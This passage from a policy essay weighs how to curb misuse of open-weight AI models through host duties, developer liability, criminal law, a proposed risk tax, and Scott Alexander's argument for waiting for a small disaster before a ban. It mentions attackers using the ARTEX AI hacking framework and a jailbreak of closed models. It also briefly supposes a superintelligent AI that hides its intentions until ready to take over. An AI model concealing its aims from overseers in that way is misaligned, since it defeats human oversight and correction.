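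Such thefts have become a business, in which criminals resell access to stolen accounts. Google's investigators saw stolen accounts run up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. Amazon found attackers using AI to search for more accounts to steal, and charging that AI use to accounts they had already stolen. If the customer has to pay the bill, the host has only a weak reason to prevent the theft. Governments could make hosts bear part of the loss, much as banks do for stolen payment cards.

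Legal duties have so far had aims other than catching criminals. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but two years later it had not adopted the rule. The November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to keep chips from Chinese companies. In the same month, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models was widespread and hard to track, and its recommendations include finding out which models are running. A register of users might help with supply risks, but it would leave out attackers because they wouldn't sign it.

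Duties on hosts work best against large operations. A host can easily miss a single question about a pathogen, and the duties don't cover someone who runs a model on a home computer. Someone refused by an American company can also try a company in a country with looser rules.

### Liability and criminal law

Breaking into a computer or making a biological weapon is already a crime in most countries, with or without AI. Pan and Cheng (2025) point out in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that a binding UN resolution also obliges every state to outlaw helping private groups get weapons of mass destruction. They want governments to affirm that this obligation includes reducing the risks from AI.

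Criminal law deters people who fear prison and whom the police can find. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry that AI will make attackers harder to trace. For now, the AI framework ARTEX makes them easier to trace, because it leaves its own name in files and accounts and makes so many attempts that it stands out in a system's records. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that later tools may be stealthier, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

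Finding the attacker is often not enough. French prosecutors are investigating the leader of an Iranian military unit and his two deputies over the supermarket attack, and are seeking international arrest warrants. None of the three is likely to appear in a French court while he stays in Iran. The threat of prison also does little to deter someone willing to die in an attack, and punishment after a pandemic comes too late to matter much.

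Liability would put pressure on developers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose presuming a developer partly responsible if somebody uses its model to cause great harm. They prefer this to licensing because good safeguards change every year and officials would struggle to keep up. The developer of a closed model could respond to a lawsuit by improving its safeguards the same day, but once an open-weight model is out, liability can only affect the next decision to publish.

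A court would first have to establish which model the attacker used, which is difficult if the model ran on the attacker's own machine. The court would then have to divide the blame. In the Greek case, the candidates include DeepSeek, ARTEX's author, and an organisation that left its keys unchanged for years. ARTEX's author withdrew the program in October and denied any part in the attacks, but people had already made copies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) mentions more than 130 variants. Even a clear judgment might be worth little against a Chinese company with no American assets, or against any company whose model caused more damage than it could pay for.

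Pan and Cheng would avoid some of these problems with a tax. Developers would pay according to how much their models could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and could reduce the bill by funding work against proliferation. A tax doesn't require proof of who caused the harm, and it applies before anyone is hurt. However, someone has to quantify the risk, which Pan and Cheng admit may not be possible with any precision. Foreign developers would also have to pay. Pan and Cheng suggest tariffs and moderate export controls for those who refuse to cooperate, so the proposal still raises the question of who can restrict what.

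### Waiting for a small disaster

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks people worried about open weights should not put their effort into a ban now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written a month after the technology companies' open letter of July 2026, he argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, even excessively, after one happens. His examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID and the break-in at Hugging Face. On this view, campaigners should fight for early action only where the first warning would come too late.

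He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready. He doesn't think hacking is, because if criminals used open models to do billions of dollars of damage, governments would ban the models long before the internet collapsed. He expects the same of bioterrorism. Most such attacks have killed nobody, and he expects AI to make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax campaign that killed two people instead of one would, in his view, be enough for a ban. Until a ban came, defenders would have a chance to prove him wrong, and people would keep AI systems that no company controls.

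Alexander also gives what he considers the strongest objection. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the interval between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement. Some simple arithmetic shows how serious this is. If small AI-assisted attacks happen at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, and the interval lasts $T$ years, then the chance of getting no warning is

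$$e^{-\lambda T}$$

With one attack every two years and an interval of one year, the chance of no warning is 61%. Alexander replies that AI would make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If the rate rose to two a year, the chance of no warning would fall to 14%, which is still uncomfortably high when a pandemic is at stake. He adds that hacking alone would probably get people's attention.

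The autumn of 2026 partly tested that last claim. *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Trump defended his policy after a summer of break-ins by AI agents. Vapor Panda, the South Korean thefts and the French refrigerators followed. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reports that in mid-November officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had stopped short of restricting the models. The attacks on a few hundred organisations evidently didn't cause a panic, but the known damage was well below the billions that Alexander had in mind, so he may still be right. In June, however, the same government had shut off two closed models over a jailbreak even though there had been no disaster, so its reactions look too erratic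 to plan around.

A late ban would also leave every model published before it in circulation. That may be tolerable for hacking, where people can repair systems and recover from losses. It is much riskier for biology, because better models could appear between the first attack and the new law, and someone might find a way to make the old ones more capable.

Legislators could reduce that risk by deciding in advance which biological tests an open-weight model would have to pass and what evidence would bring the rule into force. That would take less political effort than an immediate ban, and they wouldn't have to draft the law in the week after an attack.
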